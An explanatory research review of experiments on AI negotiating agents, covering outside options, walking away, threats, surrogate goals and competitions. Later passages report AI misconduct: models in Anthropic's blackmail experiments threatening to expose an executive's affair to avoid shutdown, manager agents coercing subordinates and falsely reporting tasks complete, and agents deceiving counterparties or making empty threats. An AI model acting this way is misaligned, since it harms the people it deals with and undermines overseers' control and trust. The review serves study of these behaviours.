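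In groups that included players presented as AI and players presented as human, those presented as AI earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 compared with £0.88). When people presented as human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The groups also left players presented as AI out of the deal somewhat more often: they shared in 83.5% of final agreements, while players presented as human shared in 88.2%. Most of the difference in earnings came from worse terms, and it remained in deals that all three players accepted.

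Bargaining theory can explain some of this without any difference in skill. In a group of three, a player's outside option is a deal with someone else. When players presented as human had one opponent presented as human and one presented as an AI, 62.9% of the two-player deals they joined were with the opponent presented as human. If others prefer human partners, an AI agent's threat to go elsewhere is weaker, and it should get worse terms even in the deals that include it. But the theory does not explain that preference, and some players may also have offered an AI less because they thought it deserved less.

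In half of the conditions, the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, as most commercial agents do. The gap was £0.148 in those conditions and £0.160 when the AI was described as independent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Opening offers in Osaka were likewise no higher when the AI had a human beneficiary. An agent that names its principal may therefore make a person less likely to refuse a low offer, but it is unlikely to get a higher offer from that person.

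## Experiments on whether AI agents use alternatives and walk away

A threat to leave is genuine only if the agent would leave when leaving is better. An agent can fail at this by accepting a deal that is worse than none, or by leaving when it could have reached a deal that was better than none. Experimenters test for the first mistake by setting up sales in which any deal would leave at least one side worse off. For example, a seller needs at least 8,500 for a machine and the buyer can pay no more than 8,000. Each side knows only its own limit, so the agents have to discover that no price will work.

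### Sales that should not happen

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a tournament among five models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. They bargained over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. In a third of them, no price could benefit both sides. Agents could make or answer offers, send messages, look up past prices or quit, and they had at most ten rounds. If they made no deal, both sides got zero. Each agent received a price limit, with instructions to make no deal beyond it and to calculate its gain before deciding.

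The study's introduction lists accepting losing deals and failing to walk away among the systematic failures of frontier models, but both were rare in the tournament. In the hopeless negotiations, buyers made losing deals at most 0.4% of the time. Sellers' rates ranged from 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

The results behind these averages depended heavily on the opponent. The published rates imply that sellers made 55 losing deals in 5,000 hopeless negotiations, 50 of them with buyers running on o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 23 of 200 negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 19 of 200, but neither sold at a loss to any other buyer. A firm could therefore test its selling agent against several buyers, see no failures, and still deploy an agent that a tougher buyer can push below its limit about one time in nine.

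The agents missed good deals more often than they made bad ones. When a profitable price existed, Gemini 2.5 Flash buyers failed to reach a deal 13.6% of the time, and even o3 buyers failed 2% of the time. Some failures are unavoidable when both sides hide their limits. But the Gemini buyers conceded faster than any others, giving up 67% of the distance between their current offer and their limit each round, so toughness doesn't explain their missed deals. They also got the worst terms, keeping 24.3% of the surplus when they reached a deal. The small models in *LLM Rationalis?* gave away even more by revealing their limits early.

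The most successful seller, o3, opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, took 77% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the possible sales. It did well even though it kept lowering its demand, which Abreu and Gul's obstinate types never do. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller and took nearly as much of the surplus, but it closed the smallest share of possible sales, 91.7%.

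### Training an agent to hold out

The same researchers trained two smaller models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behavior that earns a higher score. The 8-billion-parameter model's rate of selling at a loss in hopeless negotiations fell and then rose again.

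| Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

The larger model's rate never exceeded 0.25%, so it had little to correct.

Imitation also made the larger model too ready to refuse deals. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, it closed 97.3% of the possible sales before training but only 49.3% afterwards. Its prices on those sales were better, but not by enough to make up for the lost sales. Trained sellers took at most 68% of the surplus on average in any price bracket, and 68% of the surplus from half the sales is less than the 39.4% the model had previously taken from nearly all of them.

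Practice reversed both changes because of how the researchers scored the negotiations. The score rewarded correctly formatted actions, consistent offers and the share of the surplus the model obtained. A model earned nothing for surplus whether it quit or sold at a loss, so it had no reason to prefer quitting. Any profitable deal scored higher than either, which encouraged the model to close deals. The researchers suggest explicitly penalising deals made at a loss. A firm that rewards its agent only for closed deals would create a similar incentive and make the agent's threats to leave less credible.

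### A counterpart that leaves

When two language models bargain, it can be hard to tell which one caused a bad result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced one of them with a program whose rules they knew exactly. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but does not affect its prices or decisions.

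The program can accept an offer only if the price is within its limit. If it doesn't accept, it makes a counter-offer or leaves. It never leaves during the first four of the ten rounds, or in response to an offer within its limit. From the fifth round, its chance of leaving after an unacceptable offer is

1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4.5 + 30s + 1.5t.

Here *s* is how far the offer falls short of the program's limit, as a fraction of the range of permitted prices, and *t* rises from zero in round five to one in round ten. Suppose the program is selling the machine and will take no less than 6,000, and permitted prices span 10,000.

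| Buyer's offer | Chance of leaving in round 4 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,500 | 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 18% | 43% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 82% | 94% |

A buyer's agent can therefore bargain hard within the seller's limit without driving the seller away, but a buyer that keeps making unacceptable offers will probably lose the deal. In a hopeless negotiation, the agent can avoid a bad deal without recognising that it should leave, because the program leaves or the rounds run out. The researchers therefore recorded separately how often the agent itself ended the talks.

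Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each took part in 1,800 negotiations, of which 600 were hopeless. Qwen3.6-Plus made a deal in one hopeless negotiation, and the other 12 models made none. Eleven models were also tested on a version with real Amazon prices, and none of them made a deal in a hopeless negotiation.

This good result is partly due to the program. Suppose the buyer's limit is 8,000 and the program needs 8,500. An agent that offers 8,200 has broken its principal's limit, but the program refuses, so there is no deal. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 sometimes broke its limit in hopeless negotiations, although it never ended up with a bad deal. The models also varied in how often they ended hopeless talks themselves, and those that bargained well when a deal was possible were not necessarily better at recognising when it wasn't. An agent that stays until time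 runs out protects its principal's money, but if it had threatened to leave earlier, it was bluffing.

When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models nearly always reached one, but on widely different terms. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed 99.9% of the time and obtained 52% of the available surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 99.3% of the time and obtained 69%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, obtained only 19%, less than simple programs that conceded a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit in each round. The program that conceded 30% obtained 39% of the surplus, while the one that conceded 1% obtained 27%, so conceding slowly did not by itself lead to a larger share.

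Each model also kept its basic bargaining style when Zhang and colleagues changed the kind of counterpart it faced. Someone who can identify the model behind an agent may therefore be able to predict how the agent will concede, even if it has no negotiating record.

### Business cases and coloured chips

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had agents negotiate cases from an MBA course, and used one with no possible deal to decide which models to include. In that case, a family will sell a property only if it stays residential and the buyer discloses its plans, but the buyer wants to redevelop it commercially and must keep its plans secret. No price can resolve this, so both sides should walk away. Weaker agents often kept haggling over the price or tried to get around the restrictions with vague wording.

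The researchers started with 326 models and kept only models that reliably walked away from this case, so the final 13 are a poor guide to how often models in general fail to walk away.

GPT-5, one of the 13, also negotiated with business students near the end of their course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 was the buyer and took 60.3% of the surplus. In 40 negotiations over a job with seven terms, the students took 53.8%, but the difference from an equal split could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on that kind of case, while GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan and track the other side's interests.

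Some agents also lied more when they negotiated only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50.4% in those negotiations and 23.3% when there were several terms. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining gives agents more opportunity to make claims the other side can't check, such as quotes from elsewhere.

In many negotiations the alternative to a deal today is a better deal later, and agents can undervalue the later deal too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued most colours differently from one another, and could see each other's chips but not each other's valuations. The researchers then repeated the games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that update their estimates of the other players' valuations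 after each response.

In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the highest possible total gain and groups of people 59%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and were more likely to propose trades that would lose them money. The models also accepted early trades that left them without the chips they needed for better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but this did them little harm because they could propose again. They did best, with up to 80% in some versions of the game.

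This experiment used two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the results don't show how much a tougher opponent could have taken from these models.

### Why agents accept bad deals

One possible explanation is poor arithmetic. The four models in *PieArena* that most often accepted deals worse than their alternative were also the four least accurate at calculating what a deal was worth.

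| Model | Respected its alternative, all cases | Respected its alternative, price only | Accuracy of calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 95.0% | 99.1% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Grok-3 | 98.0% | 100% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The errors almost disappeared when the agents negotiated only a price and had to compare two numbers. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern in TERMS-Bench, where it made no deals in hopeless negotiations over a simple price. In a commercial version, where profit also depended on resale value, costs and quantity, it lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. It also walked away from 66% of those negotiations, which is hard to explain by a tendency to please.

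Giving in to pressure explains the losing sales to o3 better than faulty arithmetic or misunderstood instructions. The sales involved only a price, so arithmetic doesn't explain them. The sellers probably understood their instructions, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each respected their limits in all 800 hopeless negotiations with other buyers. But buyers rarely made the same mistake, so a general tendency to agree can't fully explain the losing sales.

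Training may still make agents too accommodating. Qian and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the generous offers in their experiment: training on cooperative conversations, cautious behavior without feedback about results, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. They did not test these separately.

TERMS-Bench tests more directly whether the other side's language affects an agent. Zhang and colleagues had models bargain against programs that followed the same pricing rules but differed in whether their messages reflected their stance or stayed neutral. All 13 models obtained less when the messages were informative, although such messages should have helped them. The loss ranged from about 1% to 6% of the available surplus, and for four models it could have been due to chance. The researchers think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that hostile ones also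 made them bargain worse. If so, a firm could protect its agent by having separate software set prices without seeing the other side's messages.

An agent can fail to follow format instructions without accepting bad deals. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 never accepted a deal worse than its alternative, but it produced a valid final contract only 68.3% of the time. It often failed because it added commentary.

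It is less clear whether newer models have overcome the problem. The models in TERMS-Bench made almost no bad deals, but even GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, made none in hopeless negotiations, so the result may reflect the test as much as progress in the models. The models also ran at their highest available level of reasoning, which a firm may not pay for in routine purchases. A better test would pit newer models against an opponent as effective as o3 was against GPT-4.1.

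### Which bargaining rule the agents follow

At a minimum, bargaining theory predicts that an agent with an alternative will avoid a losing deal. The outside-option principle and the split-the-difference rule also predict how much the alternative will improve the terms of a deal. None of these four studies distinguishes between the two rules.

| Study | Value of having no deal | Did the researchers vary it? | Results relevant to the rules |
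|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* | Zero for both sides | No | Buyers' average share of the surplus ranged from 12% to 62%, depending on the models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero in the main tests | Only in the commercial version | The program's pricing rules ignore the agent's alternative |
| Zhu and colleagues | Set by each case | No | GPT-5 took 60% in the property case and 46% in the job case |
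| Qian and colleagues | Keeping one's chips | No | The game has three players and repeated trades, so neither rule gives a simple prediction |

Both rules predict an equal split when the two sides are equally patient and having no deal is worth zero to each. The unequal splits in the tournament fit neither rule, but the rules assume that each side knows the other's position, and these agents did not. In *PieArena*, the job negotiations came close to the split-the-difference prediction, in which the two sides equally divide the value above their alternatives. Because these negotiations used only one set of alternatives, we can't tell whether the alternatives caused that result.

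The commercial version of TERMS-Bench did vary the alternative, but it can't test the rules because the other side is a program that doesn't respond to the alternative. The program sets its prices from its own position and the agent's offers, so a verbal threat to leave doesn't change them.

An agent given only a price limit also cannot tell whether the limit is what the item is worth to its own side or an offer from someone else, and this can change the predicted price. Suppose an agent selling a machine may not accept less than 8,500, and the machine is worth 10,000 to the buyer. If the machine is worth 8,500 to the seller, split-the-difference and the outside-option principle both predict a price of 9,250. If it is worth only 6,000 to the seller and the 8,500 is another buyer's offer, split-the-difference still predicts 9,250, but the outside-option principle predicts 8,500.

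In a suitable experiment, both agents would know what the machine is worth to each side, and only the buyer's alternative would vary. If leaving is voluntary and an alternative worth 1,500 moves the price from 8,000 towards 7,250, the agents are splitting the difference. The buyer's principal could then gain from an alternative that its agent should never take.

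## Experiments on explicit threats made to and by AI agents

To decide whether to leave a negotiation, an agent has to compare the offer with its alternative. If the other side makes a threat, the agent also has to judge how much the threatened act would hurt its principal and how likely the other side is to carry it out. While developing a defence against threats, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models fail at judging the harm.

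### Giving in to pointless threats

The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner, David, to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. Each scenario has three versions, which differ only in what the threatener will do if the target refuses. In the real threat, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of its own money. In the pointless threat, it will spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. A language model decides what the target should do, and they collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the target gives in.

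In preliminary runs, some models tended never to give in to threats. Others sometimes gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as frequently as to real ones.

A pointless threat can't meet the target's condition for giving in, q × h ≥ d, because the harm, h, is zero, however certain the target is that the threatener will bake the pizzas. If a model gives in equally often to real and pointless threats, its decisions don't depend on the harm. Its principal would be easy to exploit, because a threatener could credibly threaten to do something it wanted to do anyway. For example, someone who likes pineapple pizza would willingly bake one after a refusal.

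Never giving in can also violate the condition. If negative ads would cost the buyer's firm 5,000 and the seller's side is 50% likely to run them, refusing to pay 1,000 costs the buyer 1,500 more on average than paying. A policy of refusing might reduce the number of threats a firm receives, but only if threateners know about it beforehand.

Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the models' training text, in which people rarely make pointless threats. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread, the other character probably has some reason to hate that. A model trained on such text may therefore treat the threat itself as evidence of harm. This inference is reasonable when reading a story, but it fails when the threatener knows that the model makes it.

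Before running their main experiments, the researchers changed the prompt to tell the model to maximize the user's expected benefit, ignore threats that would not harm the user and give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. So the main results don't show how the models would behave without this guidance, and the researchers did not publish rates for the preliminary runs. The models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024.

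Newer models do not always give in to real pressure. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had recent models negotiate meeting times. Agents told to use coercion got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs and reached no deal in 44.7%, compared with 69.7% and 13.4% for agents told to deceive. The experiment included no pointless threats, so it doesn't show whether newer models have learned to ignore them.

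### How surrogate goals work

A surrogate goal gives threateners something harmless to threaten. In one example, Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and can threaten to spend $100 on negative ads about his business. Before she makes the threat, Bob tells his agent to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as about her spending $100 on those ads.

Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This would cost her the same amount, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have if she had threatened to run the ads. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

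The same idea applies to the sale of the machine. The seller's side demands an extra 1,000 and can run ads that would cost the seller's side 100 and the buyer's firm 5,000. Suppose the buyer's agent gives in 60% of the time, and the seller's side carries out half of the threats the agent refuses. The average results are as follows.

| | Threat to run ads | Threat to burn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's payments to the seller | 600 | 600 |
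| Buyer's losses from threats carried out | 1,000 | 0 |
| Buyer's total loss | 1,600 | 600 |
| Seller's gain, after the cost of carrying out threats | 580 | 580 |

The buyer's side is better off by 1,000 and the seller's side is no worse off. Different probabilities would change the buyer's gain, but the seller would still lose nothing. This makes the surrogate goal an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would have gone without it.

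The principal therefore doesn't need to predict the outcome. If Bob offered Alice a fixed payment to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what she could get by threatening him. A commitment never to give in would hurt Alice, so she would have a reason to commit first. She has no such reason to resist a surrogate goal.

### Four ways of building one

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make models respond to surrogate threats exactly as they respond to the matching real ones. Their simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and gave examples of how to recognise surrogate threats.

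A second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. In the most successful version, the examples paired surrogate threats with GPT-3.5's own answers to the matching real threats, so they never mentioned surrogate goals. The researchers trained the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

The third method used software to call a model three times in separate conversations. The first call checked whether the threat was to burn the threatener's own money. If so, the second rewrote it as the corresponding real threat, and the third responded to the rewritten version. Keeping the calls separate matters because a model that knew its user would suffer no real harm might be less willing to give in. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

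Fine-tuning matched the responses to real threats most closely, and the three-step method was only slightly behind. Both did much better than the simple prompt. But a principal also needs the agent to behave normally when nobody is making a threat. An agent with an aversion to money being burned might, for example, waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios to test for this problem.

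| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Average change in behavior when money may burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | A little over 5 percentage points if the model reasons first, over 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also changed how models responded to real threats, and it lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The three-step method had almost no such side effects, so it seems the best choice overall. But it requires a model that will write threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

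### Why a threatener might ignore a surrogate goal

The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate, and Bob has a reason to lie about this. If he announced the goal but secretly told his agent to ignore threats to burn money, he would avoid both the ads and the concession. If Alice suspects this, she will threaten to run the ads. A surrogate goal therefore has the same credibility problem as other commitments written into prompts or code.

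Even if Alice believes Bob, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats. In the example of the machine, lowering the agent's chance of giving in from 60% to 59% only for the threat to run ads would reduce the seller's average gain from that threat by about 10, enough to make burning money the better choice. But a threatener who has never heard of surrogate goals may threaten to run the ads anyway, and the agent will then refuse some threats it would have been better to give in to.

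Surrogate goals also don't help against a threatener who would benefit from the harm. A competitor that expects the ads to bring in 300 worth of new customers has no reason to burn money instead, and neither does a plaintiff whose claim is strong enough to win money in court.

Other threats have no clear harmless equivalent. A firm facing negative ads could respond with positive ones, but the matching response to burned money is unclear. A threat against one firm may also hurt a third party, and a surrogate threat might leave out that harm. Oesterheld and colleagues tested only situations with an obvious harmless equivalent and two possible responses, giving in or not. Their results therefore show that models can follow a surrogate goal in simple cases, but not whether others would believe that a model has one.

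### Believing claims that cannot be checked

A target often has to rely on what the threatener says about its own position to estimate q, the chance that a threat is real. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied how readily agents accept such claims. Two agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and a deal was always possible. They had up to six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

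In some versions, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of possible limits for its opponent. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful the informed agent was about its own limit and how far the uninformed agent accepted claims it could not check. Both scales ran from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Each of five models bargained with itself 80 times per version.

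| Model | Uninformed buyer: credulity | Uninformed buyer: share of the surplus | Uninformed seller: credulity | Uninformed seller: share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

The informed agents usually misled the uninformed ones, with average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26, and the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. Yet the uninformed side got more than half of the surplus every time. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will get more, because an agent that knows the other side's limit can push the price close to it.

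The offers explain the result better than the messages do. In 66% to 71% of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price the other side could not accept, because it didn't know the other side's limit. When both sides knew the limits, this happened in 5% to 7% of trials. The informed agent opened more gently and conceded more than it did when both sides were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's remark about weakness being strength, since ignorance made the uninformed agent hold out for more.

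An agent can therefore sound as if it believes a claim without acting on it. For example, a buyer's agent might politely accept that the seller has another customer but not raise its offer, so the claim doesn't affect the price. The absolute ratings also changed when a different model was the judge, so they are less precise than they look. Each model faced only itself, so these results don't show how it would respond to an opponent that is better at exploiting trust.

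The researchers produced such an opponent by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximize its own profit. They did not reward it for deception, but its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. One version trained as a seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. Blocking messages in one version of the game cut the share of deals a trained seller closed from 63% to 2.5%, though its prices stayed high. Credulity did little harm when off-the-shelf models bargained with themselves, but it can lose a model money against an agent trained for profit.

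### Threats over road space

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* examined when agents make threats of their own. In 1,080 negotiations, two agents running on Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, divided road space between self-driving and human-driven cars. Each turn, an agent wrote a private note and a private target, then sent a public message and claimed a share of the road. The agents reached a deal if their claims totaled no more than the whole road. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If they still disagreed after five rounds, the rules divided the road in proportion to traffic.

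The model also labelled the attitude of each private note and public message. "Push" meant trying to make the other side change its position, and "threat" meant promising to make things worse for it otherwise. The private and public labels matched in only 44.5% of the 4,958 turns. Only 16 private notes were labelled "threat", but when the private note was labelled "push", the public message was a threat 9.3% of the time. That is about 160 turns, based on the published figures, so the agents made at least ten times as many threats in public messages as in private notes.

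Part of this gap may come from the labelling, because the instructions for private notes defined pressure on the opponent more strictly. Even so, the agents seem to have used threats mainly to express firmness. Their claims often stayed the same when their tone changed. For example, when an agent pushed in private but only gave reasons in its public message, the private and public figures were identical in 80% of cases.

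The threats also made little strategic sense. The labelling instructions give the example of an agent threatening to raise its own claim unless the other side lowers its claim. Raising a claim could prevent a deal, but it couldn't improve the final division, which depended only on traffic. The agents had no reputation to protect either, since the researchers started each negotiation with new agents that had no memory of earlier ones.

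In one published negotiation, the human-driven cars were entitled to 22% of the road if there was no deal. In the last round, the agent for the self-driving cars lowered its claim to 65%, leaving 35% for the other side. The agent for the human-driven cars moved second, so by backward induction it should have taken the 35%, and a threat to refuse would not have been credible. It claimed 50% instead, which meant there was no deal and it got 22%.

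The researchers had told both agents to be aggressive in that negotiation. Such pairs reached a deal only about 30% of the time, while pairs told to be fair almost always did. The experiment therefore shows what one small model does when its instructions encourage conflict, but it can't show how often a commercial agent would make threats.

### Blackmail and workplace threats

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, each model handled email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

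A later forum post, *From 8B to frontier*, reran the scenario with other models and found large differences in style. A 12-billion-parameter model impersonated another employee, alluded to the affair and mentioned Kyle's wife, but never stated a threat. The larger Llama 3.1 70B stated its threat outright.

The models' choice fits bargaining theory in one respect, because revealing the secret would hurt Kyle badly and the model hardly at all. But a model that is about to be shut down gains nothing by publishing the secret after Kyle refuses, and Kyle could prevent publication by shutting the model down first.

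These experiments show that a model can recognise a secret as leverage and use it without being told to make a threat. They can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the secret and the deadline and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Because Kyle was fictional, the experiments also don't show whether a person would give in.

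*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, a 2026 study by Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), tested how a manager agent responds when a subordinate agent refuses a task. Anthropic's models never made threats, while every model from another developer did. Grok and Gemini also lied by saying the task was complete.

*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* reports that the non-Anthropic models used coercion heavily when the researchers described the two agents as manager and subordinate, and less when they described them as equals. The models were also more likely to notice that they were being tested when they played managers, so some may have been acting out the role they thought the researchers wanted. A subordinate agent usually has no salary or career to lose, so threatening it as one might threaten an employee may be nearly pointless.

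### Threats that the other side can check

Most of these experiments ended before an agent could build a record of whether it carried out its threats. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), however, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each side could see how well the other's recent actions had matched its announcements.

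The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so it's unclear how often the threats caused the de-escalation.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude Sonnet 4 made 34. GPT-5.2 often didn't carry out its threats, and opponents learned to discount them, as their private reasoning shows. Claude's actions matched its warnings more closely, and opponents took those warnings more seriously. But opponents de-escalated about equally often in response to both models, after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's.

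A reputation for honesty was not enough to make GPT-5.2's threats effective. Its actions matched its announcements 75% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. But in games without a deadline, it reliably announced restraint and then held back. Opponents treated escalation as safe, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose, and won six of eight.

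In the reputation models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts, players carry out threats early and not near the end. GPT-5.2 did the opposite. It made empty threats when a record of carrying them out would have been most useful, and acted when it had almost no future left. Its late escalation makes sense as a direct gain, because losing at the deadline was final under the rules. Its earlier restraint also twice led Gemini to expect more restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked. That expectation is an advantage in a surprise attack, but a threat works only if the opponent believes it.

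Nuclear crises are a poor guide to how often threats would succeed in trade. The scenarios described defeat in terms such as the destruction of a government. None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, whereas agents that bargain over prices routinely make concessions.

### Whether agents threaten when it pays

If agents followed bargaining theory, they would threaten more often when they had little to lose by following through, when the target had a lot to lose, or when future opponents would see what they did. None of these experiments varied the three factors separately. A better test would keep the dispute and the instructions the same, change only how much the agent would lose by following through, and count how often it made threats and how often it carried them out.

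The evidence suggests that agents mostly reproduce the language of human disputes. The driving agents made unplanned threats that could not improve the final division. Calling an agent a manager made it more coercive, although the title gave it no new way to harm a subordinate. The best evidence against this view is GPT-5.2's conduct under a deadline, since it acted when it had the most to gain. The stakes may therefore affect whether an agent carries out a threat more than whether it makes one.

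An agent may carry out a threat even when it has no reason to, so the target should not assume that such a threat is empty. The agent that turned down 35% of the road and ended up with 22% had no reason to refuse either. The target can better judge a threat by how often similar agents have carried out theirs in tests.

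## AI agents in tournaments, trial markets and incidents

Researchers wrote the scenarios for those tests, and usually the agents' instructions too. Tournaments and trial markets show more variety because many people decide how their own agents should bargain. Incidents outside the laboratory involve disputes that nobody planned. In all three settings, a party has reason to carry out a threat if b + R ≥ c, where b is the direct gain, R is the value of the record and c is the cost.

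### The MIT competition

The competition study by Vaccaro and colleagues first covered 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and they later extended it to 278 participants and 180,098 negotiations. Each entrant in the final round wrote one set of instructions that had to work in any role, and each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each scenario. In one scenario, the agents negotiated the price of a used chair. The others, a rental contract and a job contract, had several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding on the terms they cared about less.

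In the price negotiations, each agent knew its alternative to a deal, such as a used-furniture store that would buy or sell the same item at a stated price. An agent that made no deal scored zero in these negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). An agent could have both qualities. Warm agents reached more deals. When a contract negotiation ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents, but they earned more on average across all negotiations because they failed less often. Dominant agents reached fewer deals but got better terms. The better terms outweighed the lost deals in the price negotiations, but dominance brought no clear overall advantage in the contract negotiations.

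The rate of impasse, or failure to agree, links these results. Suppose an agent reaches a deal with probability p, scores s on average when it does, and scores f when it doesn't. Its average score is

ps + (1 − p)f.

The following invented figures compare two agents in a contract negotiation.

| Agent | Deals reached | Points per deal | Average if no deal is worth 500 | Average if no deal is worth 1,000 |
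|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 95% | 1,800 | 1,735 | 1,760 |
| Tough | 80% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,800 |

The accommodating agent does better when having no deal is worth 500, and the tough agent does better when it is worth 1,000. A principal with a good alternative can therefore accept an agent that loses more deals. A firm can't use the competition's averages to decide how tough its own agent should be unless its alternatives resemble those in the competition.

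The evidence that warmth causes deals is also weaker than the number of negotiations suggests. Entrants chose their own instructions, so warm instructions may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as telling the agent to settle. Vaccaro and colleagues found that gratitude and positive language were associated with agreement, but agents may thank each other once they have agreed. Long conversations were associated with impasse, perhaps because agents that cannot agree keep talking.

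An agent can also be dominant without making threats, simply by holding firm. The judges scored agents partly on the impression they left on their counterparts and on how few messages they needed, so entrants had good reason to avoid threats that might offend the other side or prolong the talks.

### When the other side walks away

One entrant told an agent named "The Art of the Deal" to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

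Whether bargaining theory explains these departures depends on the prices. Suppose a buyer's agent could get the chair from the store for $100. If the ruthless seller insisted on $120, leaving saved the buyer's principal $20, so *b* was greater than *c*. If the seller's final price was $90, leaving cost the principal $10.

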